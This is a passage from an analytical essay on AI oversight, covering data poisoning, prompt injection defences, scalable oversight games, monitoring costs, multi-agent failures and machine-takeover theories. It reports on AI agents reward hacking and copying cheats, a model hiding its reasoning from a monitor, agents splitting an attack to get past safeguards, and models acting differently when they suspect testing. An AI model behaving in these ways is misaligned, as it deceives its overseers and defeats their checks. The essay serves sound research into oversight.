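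An inspector who tested the poisoned lists alone would have found no effect, and the clean lists had nothing wrong with them. So a dataset's safety can depend on what a developer combines it with. Nobody could test every combination of public datasets, but a developer needs to test only the combination it plans to use. It can also examine the finished model as well as the data, though this examination may still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

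*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that clean answers in the data weakened an unwanted behaviour in every setup when they appeared with the trigger. The German experiment relied on an effect that earlier research had found only when the model generating the data and the model trained on it started from the same parameters. This limits how far such hidden traits can spread through AI-generated data, though many developers start from the same few open-weight models.

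### Taking data back out

A developer can easily delete a document from a training set, but that does not change a model that has already learned from it. Training adjusts the same parameters again and again for billions of documents, so no particular group of parameters holds the contents of a single document.

The reliable way to remove a document's influence from a model is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a leading model. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a document then requires retraining only one of the models, but each model is trained on less data and may perform worse as a result.

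Unlearning methods, which take less computing than retraining, adjust a finished model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, but the knowledge may still be there. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several such methods and found that a little further training on other facts restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

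Leaving data out from the start seems to work better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such texts, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could use the information if it was included in a prompt. Anthropic has worked on a method that confines dangerous knowledge to certain parameters during training, so that developers can easily remove it afterwards. Both approaches require developers to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous, so neither can target a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

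### Rules for data that nobody has read

A developer can limit what working data can cause an AI system to do. Suppose an office agent with access to a company's files visits a website with a hidden instruction to email those files to a stranger. The agent may obey, because language models receive their instructions and the material they read as the same kind of text. A filter meant to block the hidden instruction would have to recognise it in any wording.

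Rules on information flow, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to protect military secrets, avoid that problem. The system labels data on arrival, marking anything from a website "untrusted" and the company's files "confidential". Whatever the agent produces from labelled data gets the same labels. Before each action, an ordinary program checks the labels against a fixed rule, which might allow confidential data to go only to addresses the user has supplied. The stranger's address came from a website, so the program blocks the email. Neither the program nor any person has to read the website. In Beer's terms, the rule attenuates variety, because it blocks the email however the instructions are worded.

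In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, an agent that tracks where its data comes from. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action except to fill blanks in the plan, such as the date of a meeting. Ordinary software then runs the plan and records the source of each value. On a standard set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

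A website can still give such an agent a false price for a hotel room, because the labels record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. These rules also make some tasks hard. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, the plan has to depend on untrusted text, and the user must either approve the steps or give up the task. People who have to approve many steps may stop checking them closely.

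Labels also cannot remove a backdoor from the model that writes the plan. That model learned from the web, so by a strict reading of the rules everything it writes is untrusted too. In systems whose operators install them, and only there, checks on the model's actions, such as the £50 limit on refunds, still restrict the damage a poisoned model can do, even if nobody ever finds the 250 documents that poisoned it.

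## Delegating oversight to institutions and to other machines

Premise 6 is that delegating oversight does not help. One reason given is that institutions consist of people and share their limits. But institutions coordinate a great deal that none of their members could work out alone. The other reason is that machines that oversee machines need overseeing too. This is harder to answer. Automated overseers can examine far more than people can, but in experiments they have done badly against AI systems much more capable than themselves.

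### Planning an economy

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every mine and factory could not run them sensibly. Suppose its planners want to build a railway past a mountain. A tunnel would take more labour, and a detour would take more steel. To choose, they need to know how much labour a tonne of steel is worth, which depends on everything else people could do with both. They could work this out from market prices, but steel has no market price if the state owns all of it and nobody buys or sells it. Mises accepted that a lone farmer can choose between cattle and hunting without prices, because he can keep the whole business in his head.

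Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, summarise the usual history of what followed. Economists had already shown that the right prices are the solution to a system of equations, which planners could solve in principle. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, objected that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners didn't need to solve them. A planning board could announce prices, then keep raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. The board would act as a control loop, responding to errors as a thermostat does, without a model of what caused them.

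In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that planners face a worse problem, which is that nobody has the numbers to put into the equations. Much useful knowledge is about one time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Officials lose this knowledge when they compile statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

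That person's decisions still have to fit with everybody else's. Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Few of these firms know the cause. Hayek writes that the market acts as one because people's limited views overlap, "not because any of its members survey the whole field". Dyson's traffic map also works without a controlling model, though Dyson finds that unsettling, whereas Hayek called it a marvel.

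### What the calculation would cost

A Soviet economist once estimated that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for an economic plan for Ukraine, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. In the 1960s, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in under a second, though he granted that some problems might be too big for any machine.

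Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a computer would need to work out the total labour behind each product, a figure they wanted planners to have. For a loaf of bread, this is the baker's time plus the labour that went into the flour, the yeast and the fuel. Each product has its own equation, so ten million products give ten million equations. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* products, or 10²¹ steps for ten million, which would have taken a supercomputer of the mid-1980s 1.5 million years. A method that starts from a guess and improves it in rounds would have taken about three years.

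A further saving comes from the fact that a loaf needs a few dozen inputs, not ten million. With 100 inputs per product and 20 rounds of improvement, the job takes

10⁷ × 100 × 20 = 2 × 10¹⁰ steps

and the same supercomputer could finish in 17 minutes. Cottrell and Cockshott left aside the work of gathering the data, which was Hayek's main point.

Cottrell and Cockshott's method works out what a given list of final goods requires. The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long it would take to solve a harder problem, finding the plan that gets the most out of limited resources (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). With the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as the size of the problem raised to the power 3.5. He generously assumed that a desktop computer could plan for 12 million goods in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use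 to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same good in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, the problem becomes a thousand times larger and the calculation takes about 30 billion times longer, or roughly a thousand years.

This obstacle is weaker than it was. Shalizi wrote that computers a thousand times faster could produce the plan within a year. The largest supercomputers are now faster than a 2012 desktop by much more than that, though it might be hard to spread the work over all their processors. In November 2026 OpenAI also released a method, found by an AI, that solves such problems in a number of steps that does not depend on how many digits the data have. Whether such a method exists was one of two big open problems in optimisation that OpenAI settled that week, as Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly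 LP!*. Shalizi's difficulty comes from the number of goods and places, so the new method may make little difference to it.

He also describes obstacles that faster computers would not remove. Factory managers lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and he knows of no good mathematical remedy. Somebody also has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and make similar choices for millions of goods, but people disagree about these choices and change their minds once they see the result.

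Shalizi then considers a crude shortcut, cutting the problem into pieces small enough to solve and ignoring most of the links between them. He points out that each piece would look very much like a firm, and the mismatches between pieces would look like the disorder of a market. Real economies combine firms and markets in this way. He quotes Herbert Simon, an American who studied organisations, on a Martian whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market deals as red lines. The Martian would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations that plan.

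AI may enlarge the green areas. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it can turn local know-how into data that travels, and can process far more of that data than any head office could. Their example is Walmart, whose analysts in Arkansas can learn from sales records what once only the local shopkeeper knew. In their model of a headquarters and two local managers, central ownership produces more whenever

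λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes under joint direction, and α is the fraction of its value that the effort keeps if the manager works without headquarters. If α is 0.2, joint direction needs to raise productivity by just over 60%. But if the manager's knowledge cannot travel at all, their model favours leaving the shop with the manager.

For premise 6, the planning debate shows that a society can coordinate millions of decisions that nobody could calculate, but not that anybody controls the result. Tin goes to whoever pays most for it, and Shalizi objects that a market puts the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor. People who want a particular outcome need something besides the market, such as a law.

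Overseers of AI could still borrow from Hayek. A bank's staff know which payments are odd for a given customer, and a hospital pharmacist knows which doses are odd, so they are better placed than a ministry to catch an AI agent's mistakes. The ministry would then need only a few figures from each institution. But AI oversight has no signal as quick and as widely seen as a price. A tin shortage raises the price for every buyer within the same week, whereas people using an AI system that has become more dangerous may notice only that it has become more useful.

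### Loosely coupled parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained why splitting a large system into parts can work so well. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. They are often interrupted by the telephone, and when they put down an unfinished assembly to answer it, the assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies per watch.

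Suppose the chance of a call is 1% for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly about nine times in ten, since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.904. He gets as many calls as Tempus but loses only a few parts' work each time.

The parts of real systems are seldom as separate as Hora's. *The Architecture of Complexity* calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. In an office building, the air in one room reaches an even temperature within minutes, while heat takes hours to pass through the walls. So each tenant can look after their own radiator, and the caretaker needs only the average temperature of each room.

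By this reasoning, nobody has to oversee all AI systems together. A hospital can watch the agent that books its operating theatres while a city watches the system that controls its traffic lights, as long as the two systems interact little. Engineers can help limit that interaction by giving agents separate accounts and few channels to each other.

Societies do not always divide into nearly independent parts. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) argues against Simon that labour unions and business lobbies are not contained within the state, though they have a lot of influence on it. A lobby may shape both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy. A widely used AI model is similar, because a hospital, its insurer and their regulator may all rely on it. Shalizi likewise argues that economies never divide into fully separate parts, because all production competes for the same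 workers. Near decomposability is therefore partly a choice, and organisations that all buy from one supplier give some of it up, usually because doing so is cheaper.

### How machines can check machines

Even a well-divided system may produce more output than people can check, or output too difficult for them to judge. Researchers call their approach to this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and lists several methods.

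In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Suppose one AI claims that a million receipts add up to £50 million, and another says this is false. The judge cannot read them all, so the judge asks the first AI for the total of each half and checks that the two totals add up to £50 million. If the claim is false, at least one of these totals is false too, and the second AI identifies a false one. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge reads.

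Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question that a computer with a moderate amount of memory could answer, however long the computer would take. In 2020, however, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in practice a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

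Some tests of debate between AI models have still gone well. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote passages from the story that the judges could trust. Judges would have no such text to rely on in a debate about what a new drug will do in ten years.

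In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train a simple assistant that they can judge for themselves. The assistant then helps them judge a more capable AI, for instance by pointing out errors in its work, and that AI helps them judge the next. A mistake at an early stage may carry over into every later one.

Automated monitoring is the most widely used of these methods. One model checks what another does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The monitor can be weaker than the model it watches if it has better information. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's older GPT-4o model to monitor a more capable one that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, but about 60% when it could see only the actions. When the researchers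 then trained the stronger model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

### When the overseer falls behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. Language models played games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is *d* points above the Guard's, then

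chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, one 400 behind wins 9%, and one 800 behind wins 1%.

A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that is 400 points ahead there gets about ten votes out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini with that lead:

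| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer it must defend | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a program that the Guard inspects | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks the best of the four games by far, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates for all four games fall further as the Houdini's lead grows.

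Greater ability helped the Guards in debate and the wargames but hardly helped the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it mainly helped the Houdini, because stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked, though the working flaws were no better hidden.

The percentages in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over an AI of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill, and the AI to be overseen is 500 points more able. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each overseer is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, but both succeed only 18% of the time. With three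 equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%.

If the overseer's advantage is 800 points and the AI's lead is 1,000, one step of oversight succeeds 24% of the time and a chain of five steps succeeds 86% of the time. Nesting oversight in this way helps a great deal when the task favours the overseer, but hardly at all when it doesn't. A developer may be able to change the task to favour the overseer, for example by requiring an AI to submit short programs that are easy to inspect.

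Engels and colleagues add that society may have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of AI. If each round carries a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after seven rounds is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

The games' percentages are rough guides at best. They used models from early 2025, which schemed because the researchers told them to. A model that describes a convincing escape may be unable to carry it out, and people could often spot the hidden flaws immediately. The games also leave out advantages that a real overseer may have, such as access to an AI's reasoning or the power to limit what it can reach. Even so, the results are a poor basis for trusting a chain of AI overseers with anything irreversible.

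### A billion actions a day

A second difficulty with monitoring is that false alarms can far outnumber correct ones, even when the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose that AI agents take a billion actions a day and that one in a million is harmful, or 1,000 a day. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones would catch 990 harmful actions a day and raise about a million false alarms.

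The monitor catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the nearly one billion harmless ones, which produces about a million false alarms. If a person can review 200 cases a day, checking all the alarms would take about 5,000 reviewers a full day. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so each reviewer would see about one real case in a five-day week.

A second automated filter can look at the alarms before people do. Say it passes on 99% of the harmful cases, and clears 99% of the false alarms:

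| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Cases for people | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 10 | 1,001,000 | 5,005 |
| With a second filter that clears 99% of false alarms | 20 | 10,980 | 55 |
| With a second filter that clears 50% of false alarms | 20 | 501,000 | 2,505 |

The better filter cuts the staff from about 5,000 to 55, and one case in 11 is now real, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. However, it also misses another ten actions a day. The filter in the last row is too similar to the monitor and often makes the same mistakes, so it saves much less work.

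Even the first arrangement is affordable. Facebook alone had about 15,000 people reviewing posts in 2020. However, the example assumes a far better monitor than any tested in SHADE-Arena, a 2025 set of tests in which AI agents secretly pursue a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Given one sabotaged record and one honest one, the best monitor could pick out the sabotaged record about 87% of the time.

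Ten or twenty misses a day may be tolerable if each is a wrong refund, but not if each could start an epidemic. The 99% catch rate is also an average over known kinds of harm, and an AI that searched for actions the monitor misses could get many more than one in a hundred harmful actions past it.

### Who checks the checkers

If every overseer needed another overseer, the chain would never end, but people can end it with something simple enough to inspect, such as a spending limit or a small program that checks mathematical proofs. Few oversight tasks come with a proof, though, and a monitor that judges whether an email is manipulative is itself a large neural network, which is hard to inspect.

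People can test such an overseer without understanding how it works. In 2015, American officials sent undercover inspectors through airport security with mock bombs and banned weapons, and the screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. The officials didn't need to know how the screeners made decisions to measure how often they failed. Similarly, a company can insert 1,000 harmless imitations of harmful actions into a day's traffic and count how many its monitor flags.

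This works only if the overseer cannot tell the imitations from real cases. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a recent model very often considered that it might be in a test. Such a model might behave well only when it suspects a test, and so might a monitor built from one. Testers can make their imitations more realistic or draw them from records of real use, but they cannot safely imitate a catastrophe in every detail.

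An overseer may also share the flaws of what it oversees. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found, also in 2025, that models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Since a few companies supply most of the leading models, an organisation that wants an independent monitor may have few options.

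Yampolskiy has a slightly different objection to delegation, which is that people hand over the decisions. A monitor that flags doubtful payments leaves people to decide which to allow, so they keep control at what Chin and colleagues call a higher level. But this depends on them making up their own minds.

People often accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 45%, so expertise reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

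Checking an AI's answers can make oversight worse. *Confirmation bias* reports that people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In one study, showing people arguments for both sides improved their judgement when the AI was wrong, but simple methods had no overall advantage. A reviewer who clears a thousand false alarms for every real one has even more reason to stop checking.

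### Finding faults faster than people fix them

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to look for security flaws in widely used software, and it keeps a public ledger of what it finds. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% therefore had a recorded fix, though some of the others may have been recent, or fixed without anyone updating the ledger.

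Many software maintainers are volunteers. They have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the new version. An AI that finds a hundred flaws a month only lengthens the queue for a maintainer who can fix ten. It would help more if it also wrote repairs that the maintainer could check quickly. Until the repairs arrive, anyone with a similar AI may find the same flaws and exploit them.

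## Effects that arise between systems and escape their makers

Premise 7 is that what escapes control grows. Landry and Ellen are referring to machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without people, which nobody has built. Existing systems can still test part of the premise. They provide good evidence that systems can do harm together when each one works as its owner intended, and that bad behaviour can spread from one AI agent to another, but much less evidence that such effects keep growing when people try to stop them.

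### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and regained most of it almost as quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this "flash crash" as an example of a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input.

American regulators published their account of the crash that September. An investment company had been selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price tracked the largest American shares. Its program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and sold regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume,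 so the investment company's program sold faster.

A simplified model shows how this can run away. Suppose other traders account for B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale. Then

volume next minute = B + 0.09 × *m* × volume this minute

If *m* is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If *m* is 12, then 0.09 × *m* is 1.08, so the volume keeps growing and the program sells faster and faster. The owner could have tested the program alone for years without seeing this, because *m* depends on what other people's programs do.

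Economists still disagree about what caused the crash. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the fast trading programs made it worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not start it.

The futures price stopped falling when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. Since 2013, trading in a share has stopped for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% below the previous day's close. That happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed the same day each time.

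People can stop all the programs for a few minutes without knowing which ones are interacting or why. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, a pause is a many-to-one action. But a pause can backfire. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week because traders had rushed to sell before a halt took effect.

A stock exchange also has the advantage that every trade passes through its own computers. Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses for other safety-critical systems when their behaviour crosses some threshold. This could work for a power grid with one operator, but nobody can pause all the agents that meet on the open web.

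### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, even if each does what its owner wants. Agents may also collude where people want them to compete, as in a market.

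In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher prices. A regulator inspecting either program would find no instruction to collude.

Hammond and colleagues describe several conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, or no way to make promises that others can trust. Competition may select for aggressive agents. A small change may spread through a network, and agents that adapt to one another may become unstable. A group of agents may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and it gives attackers more places to attack than a single agent does. They also report that in many simple mathematical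 models of learning agents, chaotic behaviour becomes typical as the number of agents grows, though they knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems.

Their report came out in February 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still rare. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three prominent cases from the past year. In one, hackers got past an AI's safeguards by dividing an attack among several agents. An agent that would refuse to break into a company may well agree to list the company's public servers, and another may agree to test a password form. In another case, which METR (2026) investigated, OpenAI agents came across an unsanctioned message board and joined an attack on Hugging Face. Anderson concludes that a group of agents is often unsafe even when each member seems safe alone.

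### Cheating that spreads

The incidents show that groups of agents can go wrong, but not how much of the trouble comes from contact between the agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions for each one before running it.

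Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. A comparable test of a calculator would require 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it instead wrote code to produce the wrong answer. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

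The results below are from several experiments with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied identical code less often without it. The record also shows agents a method that passes the test when honest code cannot, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

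Some agents cheated without having seen a bad example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated.

He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheating agent in each network and removed the "accepted" labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the planted agent had only six neighbours, and the initial 11% was about 21 agents per network, not counting the planted one, so most of the early cheating must have started in some other way. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates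 fail, which may partly explain this. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In small teams whose record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut that number to 12, and two cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated.

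Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI one, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. All his tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments.

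Something similar happened without a planted cheat when Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures and one of them found a way to fool the grader. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread in 27 minutes, and that 14% of the agents used it while about a quarter reported it. In Beer's terms, the alarm worked but did not reach the next level up. According to *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian's forum post about DeepMind's paper, nobody was monitoring the place where the agents sent their complaints.

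Uncontrolled behaviour can therefore spread between today's agents without anyone intending it. How far it spreads depends on the task, the model and simple measures such as a second warning. This is a weaker claim than premise 7, which requires growth that no measure can hold back.

### Influence lost through sensible decisions

A society can also lose control without any agent misbehaving. Imagine a manufacturer that lets an AI choose its suppliers because its competitors' AI systems do this faster and more cheaply. Its bank lets an AI decide which manufacturers get loans. Suppliers then adapt their offers to the AI that chooses them, and manufacturers adapt their accounts to the AI that decides on loans. Each manager has a good reason to use AI and could stop, but one who stopped alone would lose business to those who continued.

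*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many such decisions could permanently deprive humanity of its influence, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system seeks power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work.

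If AI did nearly all the work, people would have less influence over both the economy and the state. Workers without wages would have little to spend and no labor to withhold in a strike. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need of its citizens' consent, and the companies could use their wealth to influence its laws. Losses in one area would make those in another harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

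Oil states offer a test of this argument. Some political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues are less democratic because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least if they are already strong. However, Norway still needs people to work, so it is an imperfect test of a world in which almost nobody does.

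The argument also depends on how far AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. Voters losing their jobs might slow that progress, but they might have little time to do so, since Anthropic thinks agents could plausibly interact with one another more than people do before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well.

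Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that people could reduce while they still have votes and wages. Landry and Ellen go further, arguing that once self-sufficient machines exist, nothing people or machines do can prevent disaster.

### Machines that maintain themselves

Landry and Ellen's theory is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material that something is made of, which for computers is mainly silicon and metal. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts about the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and last over time. This excludes today's AI systems, which depend on human miners, engineers and electricians.

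In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo sets out the theory with Ellen's help, without taking a position on whether it is true. He assumes a superintelligence that starts out with goals people would approve of, and treats it as a population of parts. His nine claims are, in short:

1. No system can fully sense, model or influence its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
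3. Some of these effects will make some of its parts favour growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours such parts.
5. Holding them back takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, parts that best serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. What machines need physically is incompatible with what living things need.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over life.
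9. The machines therefore eventually destroy all life as a side effect, whatever their original goals.

Ellen supports the first claim by dividing control into five steps, each with its own limits:

| Step | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Sensing the surroundings | Sensors are local and noisy, and a difference too small to measure can grow |
| Modelling them | A machine cannot model code that it will learn from inputs it has not yet received |
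| Simulating how effects spread | There may be no shortcut, so the simulation may be too slow |
| Comparing the effects with what is safe | Very different harms need a common scale, and somebody must choose the safe values |
| Correcting what is wrong | Corrections take time and act locally, and they change what the machine senses next |

These limits are real, but a thermostat has most of them too, so Ellen needs the other claims to show that control is insufficient.

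His next point concerns everything outside this control loop. A hypothetical chip factory that runs and repairs itself illustrates this. Its controller tracks temperatures, faults and output, and perhaps some listed pollutants. But the factory also warms a river, shakes the ground and releases traces of hundreds of compounds. Most of these effects make no difference to how the factory runs. But if one compound kills the plants whose roots have been cracking its pipes, the factory breaks down less often, so the machines build more factories of the same design, and these release more of the compound. This happens without any plan in the system to kill plants or any control signal that tracks the effect.

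Ellen argues that whatever happens to help machine parts survive and multiply would constantly become more common, at every scale from circuits to supply chains. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so nothing in this process would keep the Earth within the range that people need. Ellen reports that Landry estimates ecosystems would be gone in under 500 years. He expects machine evolution to be that fast because machines can copy code almost instantly and build new hardware in days or months, and because they start with abilities that people have already developed.

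The claim that machines and life are incompatible is weaker than Petillo suggests when he calls it uncontroversial. He points out that chipmaking uses deadly chemicals and temperatures. But chip factories confine these within their equipment, and people work around it at ordinary room temperature. Ellen could reply that factories do this because people work there and neighbours complain. Another objection is that machines could move most of their industry into space. Defenders of the theory answer that in a large enough population of machines, some would eventually come back.

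### Controlling a jet and controlling what jets do

Petillo thinks critics underestimate the problem because they have the wrong kind of control in mind. Engineers control a jet very well in the sense that they know what they want it to do and keep its behaviour close to that, so it seldom crashes. They have made far less effort to control jets' effects on the world, such as noise, emissions, and new kinds of trade and war. Some of these effects influence what engineers build. Once air forces want jets, for example, military money influences which jets come next.

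His other example is the plough. It let farmers produce more food, which was all its inventors can have wanted. It also helped bring about dense populations, rulers who lived off the surplus, and large wars, all of which created demand for more inventions.

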